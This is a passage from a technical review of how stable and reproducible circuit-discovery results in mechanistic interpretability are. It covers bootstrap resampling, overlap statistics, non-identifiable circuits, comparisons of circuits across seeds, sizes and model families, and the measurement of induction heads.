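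Circuits also overlap by chance. The IOI circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and two random sets of 26 heads share 26 × 26/144 = 4.7 heads on average. Together they contain about 47.3 different heads, so their Jaccard index is about 0.10. If each set contains a fraction $p$ of all components, the chance level is roughly $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.005 for circuits with 1% of the edges and 0.33 for circuits with half of them, so an index is hard to interpret without the circuit's size.

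### Resampled prompts and changed settings

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation. They assume that each edge has a true average effect over all the prompts a task could include, and that a study estimates this effect from a sample. To see how much the circuits vary, they bootstrapped the original dataset 100 times, drawing prompts at random with repeats allowed, and reran EAP-IG on each new set. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets from the same prompt generators.

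The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and "greater-than", in which the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
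| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The two perfect scores are less impressive because that circuit usually has only one edge. The averages over the five rows with all three tests are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

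This order is odd because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing fresh prompts, so it should give similar results to new datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism survives changes in the prompts. A difference between the datasets is at least as likely an explanation. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs but on only 15% with new datasets, and resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap. The 66% disagreement also means that some of the least stable circuits matched the model poorly. On IOI in GPT-2 small, where the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts, overlap between circuits was much higher.

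The researchers also patched every edge exactly for that model and task. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. With plain edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the two are equal, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to separate strong edges from weak ones but not to rank edges with similar scores, even though a cut-off has to include some of those and exclude others.

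Changing the settings had larger effects. One variant of EAP-IG blends the prompts, and another blends the activations inside the model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the first kept 20 edges and the second kept 5, with one edge in common (a Jaccard index of 0.042). Yet the two circuits disagreed with the model about equally often, on 11% and 10% of prompts.

Part of the variance may be avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a modified method, CEAP, which gave more stable circuits than EAP-IG across samples of 1,000 prompts and was about as faithful. The paper also reports that different prompt templates activate different circuits in the same model. If so, a dataset that mixes templates yields a blend of several circuits that depends on the proportion of each template.

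The way ties are broken can greatly affect how similar two circuits look. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs. They compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in two versions of the model, an ordinary one and one with 75% of its weights held at zero. The similarity index was 0.666 on proofs that both versions solved. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When ties were broken at random, the index fell to 0.028.

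Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an index of 0.163, close to a random baseline of 0.155. These figures compare two separately trained networks, so they don't measure repeatability. Repeated extraction from a single network gave 0.78 to 0.80 for groups of connections, but the random baseline at 75% sparsity was 0.75 to 0.77. Baselines can be this high when the pool is only slightly larger than the selection. For example, two random picks of ten items from a pool of twelve overlap by about 0.71.

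### Circuits with almost nothing in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searches for different circuits in GPT-2 that perform the same task. Its method learns which edges to keep, then runs again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. On IOI, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit scored the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt. The two circuits share 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.041), while random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46.

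The penalty exaggerates the effect but does not create it. In 20 runs that differed only in their random starting values, the circuits averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy, and only 20 edges appeared in all of them. The number of edges common to every run cannot rise as runs are added, and 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, so this result is weaker evidence against a common core than Chen and colleagues suggest. Shared edges also account for much of the performance, since a core of 11 edges, found by intersecting circuits, scored over 90% by itself.

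The researchers extracted a three-edge circuit from this core, and it was 86.7% accurate. It runs from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. With its other inputs at zero, the head has little information about where to attend, so it may lower each name's score once per mention. That would lower the repeated name's score most and leave the correct name with the higher score. If so, the circuit's correct answers are weak evidence of how the intact model does the task.

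Accuracy is also an easy target, because a circuit only has to rank one name above the other. Using a different search method, Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues compared this target with a stricter one, which requires the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The lowest overlap between any two runs was 0.064 with the accuracy target and 0.340 with the stricter one. Some of the variety therefore comes from using an easy target, although 0.340 is still far from agreement.

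### Whether there is one circuit to find

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether circuits are identifiable, a statistical term for quantities whose value unlimited data would settle. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. The median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five.

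Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect the same in large models. A transformer's output is roughly a sum of contributions from many edges. With thousands of edges, there are so many possible subsets that some will have nearly the same sum despite sharing few edges. These subsets will also give the same answer if the right answer scores well above the alternatives.

More data cannot solve this problem, which the bootstrap also fails to detect. If a search always returned the same one of the 85 XOR circuits, its standard error would be zero even though the other 84 fit equally well. Preferring the smallest circuit helps only partly, since Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation. They also question whether one extra node is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

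They acknowledge that tiny networks may not be representative, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger ones should show why. They also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model.

### Stable function with unstable structure

Different circuits found for the same model and task may be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five models from Pythia, a family of public language models trained on the same text. Each model was given a random sequence of words followed by a partial repeat, and had to produce the word that came next in the original sequence. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. They generated three independent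 datasets for each of these five conditions and ran ACDC on every dataset for each model, which gave 75 circuits.

They preferred ACDC to EAP-IG because EAP-IG ranks each edge independently and so can keep a disconnected set of edges that does not work as a circuit. EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. The table compares circuits from repeated draws of the same band. The chance levels come from the formula above.

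| Model | Edges kept | Chance index | Index between draws | Accuracy on another draw ÷ accuracy on own draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.795 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.589 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.446 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.478 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.385 | 1.017 |

The circuits varied a lot in structure, but each worked as well on prompts from another draw as on prompts from its own. The overlap between circuits from different bands was only 0.013 to 0.032 lower than the overlap between repeats within a band. Edges that appeared in just one band's circuits helped 81–97% as much on the other bands as on that band. In every model above 70M parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

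Bayat Makou and colleagues also showed that their method can detect a real difference in mechanism, rather than always finding circuits interchangeable. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, which were to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorized table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. Repeated circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

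The evidence that the 75 circuits "implement the same computation" is weaker at the level of individual prompts. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. These circuits averaged 88–96% accuracy, depending on the model, so they would agree on about 79–92% of examples even if their mistakes were independent. Although the circuits succeed equally often, this level of agreement doesn't clearly show that they fail on the same prompts.

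Mahale's results support the same conclusion. Across his many combinations of settings, circuits of a given size resembled one another more than random circuits did. But their functional agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.0146, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale varied the analyst's choices on one task in one model, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly varied the prompts. Both could be right, because function may be stable when researchers repeat a procedure but not when they change it.

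### Guaranteeing a stable circuit

Another response is to keep only the stable parts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, introduce a voting procedure that works with any discovery method. They delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability $p_{\text{del}}$, run the method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. The procedure includes a component if the share of runs that include it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and excludes it if the share that exclude it exceeds $\tau$. Otherwise the procedure abstains, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit.

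With 99.9% confidence, each in-or-out decision then stays the same after any $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. With the settings that Anani and colleagues use for image models, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single edit. The largest radius they report is 59, and by the same formula it requires deleting about 99% of the examples in every run. That works only with a large dataset.

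Certified circuits are smaller than ordinary ones. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the underlying method, the certified circuit kept 12.9% of the edges and the ordinary one kept 30%, both with 100% accuracy.

However, the guarantee covers only edits to the dataset, not a different discovery method, a different way of corrupting the prompts or an entirely new set of prompts. Stability also does not imply correctness. A rule that always breaks ties in numerical order would pass the vote easily because it makes the same arbitrary choice in every run.

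### Which result can carry an error bar

An edge's membership in a circuit can have an error bar if researchers report it as a frequency. If a search includes an edge in 70 of 100 runs on resampled data, the frequency is 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.05. *CIRCUS* (2026) calculates similar frequencies across analysts' settings instead of datasets, and cautions that they depend on which settings are included. A frequency of 0.5 is also ambiguous. The edge may be marginal, or it may be essential in half the runs because a second edge can do the same job. Frequencies are therefore useful for describing one model, but their average would be hard to interpret.

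Researchers can also report an interval for a circuit's function. Bayat Makou and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.990 to 1.007 for the accuracy ratio across draws. To pool such results, researchers would need to agree on a test of whether two circuits do the same thing. Agreement on individual prompts, corrected for chance, would be a better test than equal accuracy, which is too weak.

The score is the easiest result to use in a meta-analysis. In the bootstrap runs on IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuit's rate of disagreement with the model averaged 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.027. The standard deviation across bootstrap runs is an estimate of the standard error, so this result could be used directly in the inverse-variance formula. Each run repeated the search, so the 0.027 includes variation from finding different edges. Testing one finished circuit on more prompts leaves out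 that variation and makes the standard error too small.

A reviewer would still have to check which parts of the model the test left active, because bootstrapping would not reveal the effect of that choice. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of the components in their shared core, instead of only the selected edges, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by choosing a single component in advance and measuring its effect. This effect is an ordinary average over prompts, with no cut-off and no competing circuits. With exact patching and a standard deviation of half the mean, 100 prompts would give a standard error of 5% of the mean. But pooling results across models would require choosing the same component in each one, and head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small has no obvious counterpart in other models.

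## The same task in other seeds, sizes and architectures

A head's number within its layer does not help a reviewer find its counterpart in another model, because the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged, so nothing in training ties a function to a particular number.

### Matching without a template

Brain-imaging researchers can pool locations across studies because they map every scan to a standard brain. Wu, Xiao and He (2026), in *Language processing in the autistic brain*, combined 45 imaging studies of autistic and non-autistic people. Each study reported its peaks of activity as three coordinates, and the reviewers converted any in the older Talairach space to the now standard MNI space. Their software estimated each study's effect size at every point of a 2-millimetre grid and pooled the studies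 point by point. Seven of the 30 studies in the group comparison had found no significant difference anywhere, but they still contributed, because the lack of a reported peak at a location limits how large the effect there can have been.

A list of attention heads cannot be pooled this way. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways components of different models might correspond.

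| Axis | Two components correspond if they |
|---|---|
| Functional | Do the same job |
| Positional | Occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth |
| Developmental | Appear at a similar point in training |
| Relational | Interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | Occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

Trott treats function as the minimum requirement and the other four as additional evidence. He tested two of those four on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in 36 Pythia networks (nine training runs at each of four sizes). The heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes, although any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Position was less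 consistent. In the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured where the heads attend, but not how removing them affects the model.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched heads by their attention patterns. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, with 50 runs of each configuration of up to eight layers and five runs of each 12-layer one. To match head $h$ of run $m$, they compared its attention with that of every head $j$ in the same layer of another run $n$, using the same prompts. They kept the best match and averaged over the other runs:

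$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m} \max_{j}\; \bar{s}(h, j_n)$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs and $\bar{s}$ is the average cosine similarity of the two attention patterns, which is 1 if they are proportional. In an eight-layer model, the average score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Training with weight decay, which keeps weights small, made heads considerably more stable. But taking the best of several candidates inflates the score, and two heads can have the same best match. In deeper layers, the unstable heads were more important to the model than other heads in their layer, so a review limited to heads with good matches would miss some of the most important ones.

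In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare models without matching their components. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The score, called congruity, is 0 if the variant is always closer and 1 if neither is closer on average. On IOI, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier reports that the two families use different circuits. However, models in a family also share training data and a tokenizer, either of which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differ.

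### Retraining GPT-2 small

Two models can differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training data. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five networks of the same architecture that a Stanford project trained from different seeds.

Their test transfers an answer from one prompt to another. The two prompts repeat different names, so the right answer is "Mary" in the first and "John" in its partner. The researchers ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last word with the same heads' outputs from the partner prompt. The transfer succeeded if the model then preferred the partner's answer. For each model, they took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They defined circuit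 size as the smallest number of heads that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest sufficient set (layer.head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 8.7, 10.5 |
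| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 8.7, 9.0 |

Wang and colleagues classify all three heads in GPT-2 small as S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. In the retrained models, the head numbers vary but the depths are similar, with one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10.

He and colleagues conclude that equally accurate models have different circuits, because GPT-2 small needs three heads and the others need two. But circuit size is sensitive to the cut-off. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 would add one head each to the circuits of GPT-2 small and two of the retrained models. At a cut-off of 0.95, the circuit in one retrained model went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 97%.

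The success rate of the best pair is a better effect size because it has no cut-off. Across the five retrained models it averages 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.033. Prompt sampling accounts for only about 0.005 of this, so almost all of it is variation between training runs. A prediction interval for a sixth run would start at about 0.84 and extend past the maximum of 1. GPT-2 small scored 0.466, far below that interval. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on different data with a different recipe, and the retrained models also scale their attention scores differently. At least one of these differences seems to matter far more than the seed.

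Changing the seed occasionally changes which layer a model relies on, not just the head numbers. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models trained on nested brackets. Most runs relied on attention in layer 1, but one extra seed reached similar accuracy with attention in layer 0.

He and colleagues also tested seven instruction-tuned models from three families, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Most circuit sizes are known only as ranges, because one working set of heads is enough to set an upper limit, but setting a lower limit requires ruling out every smaller set. On IOI, the circuit has exactly 3 heads in the smallest model and 2–7 in the largest. A size of three fits all seven models, so these results give no evidence that circuit size varies between them. On factual recall, the circuit has exactly three heads in Qwen2.5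 0.5B, two in the 1.5B model and three in the 3B model, so its size does vary, but it does not grow steadily with model size.

### Training time and model size

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia suits this because its developers saved 154 checkpoints of each size. At each checkpoint, the study used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on IOI and three other simple tasks.

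Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of different sizes, about when the models learned IOI. Later in training, individual heads sometimes lost their roles and others took over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models had larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues conclude that a circuit found in a small model can be informative about a larger one.

The evidence for a shared algorithm is partly a result of what the researchers looked for. They scored heads on behaviours that earlier work had described, mostly in GPT-2 small, so they could have missed an unfamiliar mechanism. The IOI dataset had only 70 prompts, and all the models came from one family.

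Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict. They hurt performance in the original IOI circuit because they lower the correct name's score, but they help in Pythia because both names already score highly by that point and the heads mainly lower the repeated one. A meta-analysis that matched these heads by function and averaged their effects could get a figure near zero, although the heads matter in both model families.

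### Pythia and Qwen2.5

Model families differ in many ways at once, which complicates comparisons between them. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, every attention head has its own keys and values, the vectors that determine where it attends and what it copies. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, most damaging first, and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage to a task.

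| Model | IOI | Repeated sequences | Factual recall (shared facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Model fails the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention and argues that architecture predicts circuit concentration better than size does. He acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe.

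There are other reasons for caution. Venkatesh says that removing one set of shared keys and values disrupts every head that uses it, which is six or seven heads in these Qwen models. If each removal in the experiment did this, the counts for the two columns of models are in different units. The factual-recall prompts also differed, since Pythia completed sentences while Qwen answered questions. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on that task, the paper reports one head in its table and eight in its text.

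In the two larger Qwen models, the critical IOI head is in layer 0, the first layer. Removing heads from this layer can break a model even if they have no specific role in the task being tested. When Xu removed five random layer-0 heads from OLMo 1B, its accuracy at continuing sequences such as days of the week fell by an average of 57.5 percentage points. Venkatesh's control was a random head from a middle layer, so it does not show whether removing other layer-0 heads would do similar damage.

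Results from He et al. support the same suspicion. In the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B, no single head or pair of heads could transfer the IOI answer 90% of the time. The two measurements are compatible, because a model can depend on a head that does not carry the answer. But the "circuit size" can be one head or at least three, depending on which measurement a researcher uses.

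### Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Xu compared three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B use all their parameters for every token. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, has about 7 billion parameters but sends each token through only 8 of 64 blocks called experts. For each model, Xu selected heads by their attention pattern, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in how often the right answer ranked first. The table gives the changes for IOI in percentage points.

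| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models prefer the right name to the wrong one on over 99% of prompts, yet each depends most on a different type of head. The first row averages −17 points, at least 20 points from every model's result.

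Xu checked the name-mover and S-inhibition results against ten random sets of heads from the same layers. Removing random heads from OLMoE lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on average, compared with 18 for the name movers. In the OLMo control for name movers, removing random heads lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on average (standard deviation 8.8), so the name-mover effect is much less certain there.

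Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of outcome measure. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE hardly changed how often the right name ranked first, but it cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so by logit difference these heads matter in OLMoE too.

Three more tasks bring the study to 12 combinations of task and model. Xu reports that no two have the same most important type of head "at the same effect size". Matching effect sizes is such a strict requirement that this would be true of almost any set of results. Previous-token heads were the most important type in both OLMo and OLMoE on a task about which person lives in which city, with drops of 32 and 38 points. They were also the most important type in OLMoE on two other tasks. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models build many abilities on these heads, but acknowledges that the idea is based on one such model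 and that a different seed might have given a different result.

### Differences that any task would show

Two models can have similar circuits for a task because the components in those circuits are important for almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested for this within each of five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, using six tasks. For each prompt, the researchers selected the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts. They did the same for individual MLP neurons.

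| | Heads and MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of a prompt's circuit found in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and whole MLPs were consistent across prompts but not specific to a task, while neuron circuits were task-specific but varied between prompts. The main results use zero ablation, but for heads and MLPs the effects correlated at 0.97 with those from mean ablation. The study included no models above 4 billion parameters and no tasks with long answers.

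The method used to find a circuit affected the result more than the task did. Circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, but those that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an index of only 0.23. Comparisons of circuits across models should therefore use the same method throughout and include an unrelated task as a baseline. If two models' IOI circuits are no more alike than one model's IOI circuit and the other's arithmetic circuit, their similarity is not specific to IOI.

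Circuits can also differ between architectures simply because the models have different numbers of components. MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models, but at most 41% in Llama-3.2-3B. Gemma has 26 MLPs among 234 components, so a circuit with 10% of the components, or about 23, can consist entirely of MLPs. Llama has 28 MLPs among 700 components, so MLPs can make up only about 40% of its circuits, which have about 70 components. The contrast may reflect the number of heads per layer rather than how the models solve the tasks.

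### Whether there are enough models for a meta-regression

A meta-regression adds a moderator $x_i$ to the random-effects model:

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + \zeta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the expected change in the effect when the moderator rises by one unit, and the variance of $\zeta_i$ is the heterogeneity that the moderator does not explain. If two moderators always change together, a regression cannot separate their effects. The table shows how much this limits existing comparisons.

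| Source | Networks | What varies | What changes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, retrained models | 5 | Seed | Nothing by design |
| He and colleagues, GPT-2 small against these | 6 | Developer | Data, recipe, attention scaling |
| Trott | 36 | Seed, size | Depth, width and number of heads change with size |
| Bali and colleagues | 26 configurations, 5 or 50 runs each | Seed, depth, heads per layer, MLPs, weight decay | The 12-layer models have different training data |
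| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | Size, training time | Depth, width and number of heads change with size |
| Venkatesh | 6 | Attention type, size | Data, tokenizer, recipe, some prompts |
| Xu | 3 | Family | Data, tokenizer or architecture, depending on the pair |
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | 5 | Family, instruction tuning | Data, tokenizer, heads per layer |

Deeks and colleagues repeat the usual advice to have at least ten studies for each moderator, and warn that even ten may be too few if the moderator is unevenly distributed. Wu and colleagues examined two moderators, the participants' age and whether the language was spoken or written, with about 30 studies in each analysis.

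Together, these works tested IOI in roughly 30 networks, but they measured different things, including the heads needed to transfer an answer, the heads whose removal breaks the task, the connections needed to keep 80% of performance, and the accuracy lost without one type of head. The largest group measured the same way is He and colleagues' 13 networks. Six of those share one architecture, and six of the other seven have circuit sizes known only as ranges.

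Claims about architecture have the least support. Venkatesh's six models come from two families, Pythia and Qwen, and attention type never varies within a family, so the comparison has only two observations. Adding more sizes of either family would not help. Xu's 12 combinations likewise come from only three models.

Regression across seeds and sizes is already feasible when one team takes the same measurement in every network. Trott regressed the timing and strength of previous-token attention on model size across his 36 networks. Larger models developed this attention slightly earlier and more strongly, but the shape of the relationship is uncertain because there were only four sizes. Bali and colleagues' networks would support a regression with several moderators, but the team measured the stability of attention patterns rather than a component's effect on a task.

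Venkatesh recommends training matched models with and without grouped-query attention to test the effect of attention type. Each version would need several seeds, since a single pair could differ by chance.

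## Induction heads as a finding reported in many models

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the model has just read "A" again, the head makes "B" more likely as the next token (the unit of text a model reads and predicts). Researchers identify induction heads by this behaviour, so they don't have to match head numbers between models. The test uses random tokens, so it works on any language model. Induction heads look more ready for pooling than most circuit findings. *Verdicts*, an online guide to grading mechanistic claims, names them as the strongest candidate for its second-highest grade.

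### The two-head mechanism

The usual mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds information to each token about the token before it. "B" now carries a label showing that it followed "A".
2. When the model reaches the second "A", the induction head compares it with these labels and attends to "B".
3. The induction head copies "B" to the output, which raises its logit.

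A one-layer model can't form induction heads, because each head computes attention only from the two tokens it compares, without information about what preceded either of them.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position. Both mechanisms produce the same behaviour, so finding that behaviour in a new model does not show which mechanism the model uses. A forum post, *Some common confusion about induction heads*, criticises many texts for introducing the heads by their mechanism and then citing evidence about heads that researchers identified by behaviour.

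### Scoring heads on random tokens

To find induction heads, researchers give the model $T$ random tokens followed by the same $T$ tokens again, and calculate a prefix-matching score for each head:

$$S = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} A_{T+i,\,i+1}$$

Here $A_{j,k}$ is the share of attention the head gives to position $k$ from position $j$. The token at position $T+i$ repeats the one at $i$, so an induction head at $T+i$ should attend to position $i+1$. A head that always does so scores 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models and found that the best head in each scored between 0.869 and 0.978, whereas a random head would score about 0.011.

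The test varies between papers. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) used 50 tokens twice, and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) used 1,000 common tokens twice. A longer sequence has more wrong positions a head could attend to, so the same head might score differently on each test.

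The rules for deciding which heads count as induction heads vary even more. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts every head that scores above 0.3. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) sets its cutoff at the bend in the curve of sorted scores, but keeps that cutoff between 0.1 and 0.3. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads, which gives about three in GPT-2 small and 24 in the largest GPT-2, regardless of how those heads behave. The number of induction heads in a model is therefore usable as an effect size only if every study applies the same rule.

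Yin and Steinhardt found that the highest induction score in a model rises slightly with model size, while the average score of the top 2% of heads falls. One likely reason is that the top 2% in their smallest model is a single head, and the maximum in a larger model is taken over more heads.

Prefix matching also covers only half of the definition of an induction head, since it measures where a head attends but not how the head affects the output. Olsson and colleagues added a copying score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly a head raises the logit of the token it attends to. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that helped with translation scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Their larger models also had a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. A reviewer who relied on prefix matching alone would count these as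 induction heads, although they make the repeated token less likely.

### The evidence from 34 models in 2022

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured it by how much easier prediction becomes as a text goes on:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

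$L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, in units called nats. (The 2022 paper subtracts in the other order, so a reviewer would have to reverse its signs.)

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines 34 models, from one-layer networks to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Some of the small ones had only attention layers. In every model with more than one layer, the difference between the loss at token 50 and the loss at token 500 rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed during the same period. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. One-layer models showed neither change, but both appeared when the researchers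 modified the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads.

The paper grades its own evidence. The table shows the grades for the claim that induction heads produce the majority of in-context learning.

| Line of evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads form when in-context learning improves | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium | Medium | Weak |
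| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | – |
| Some of the heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| The weights show how the heads work | Weak | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |

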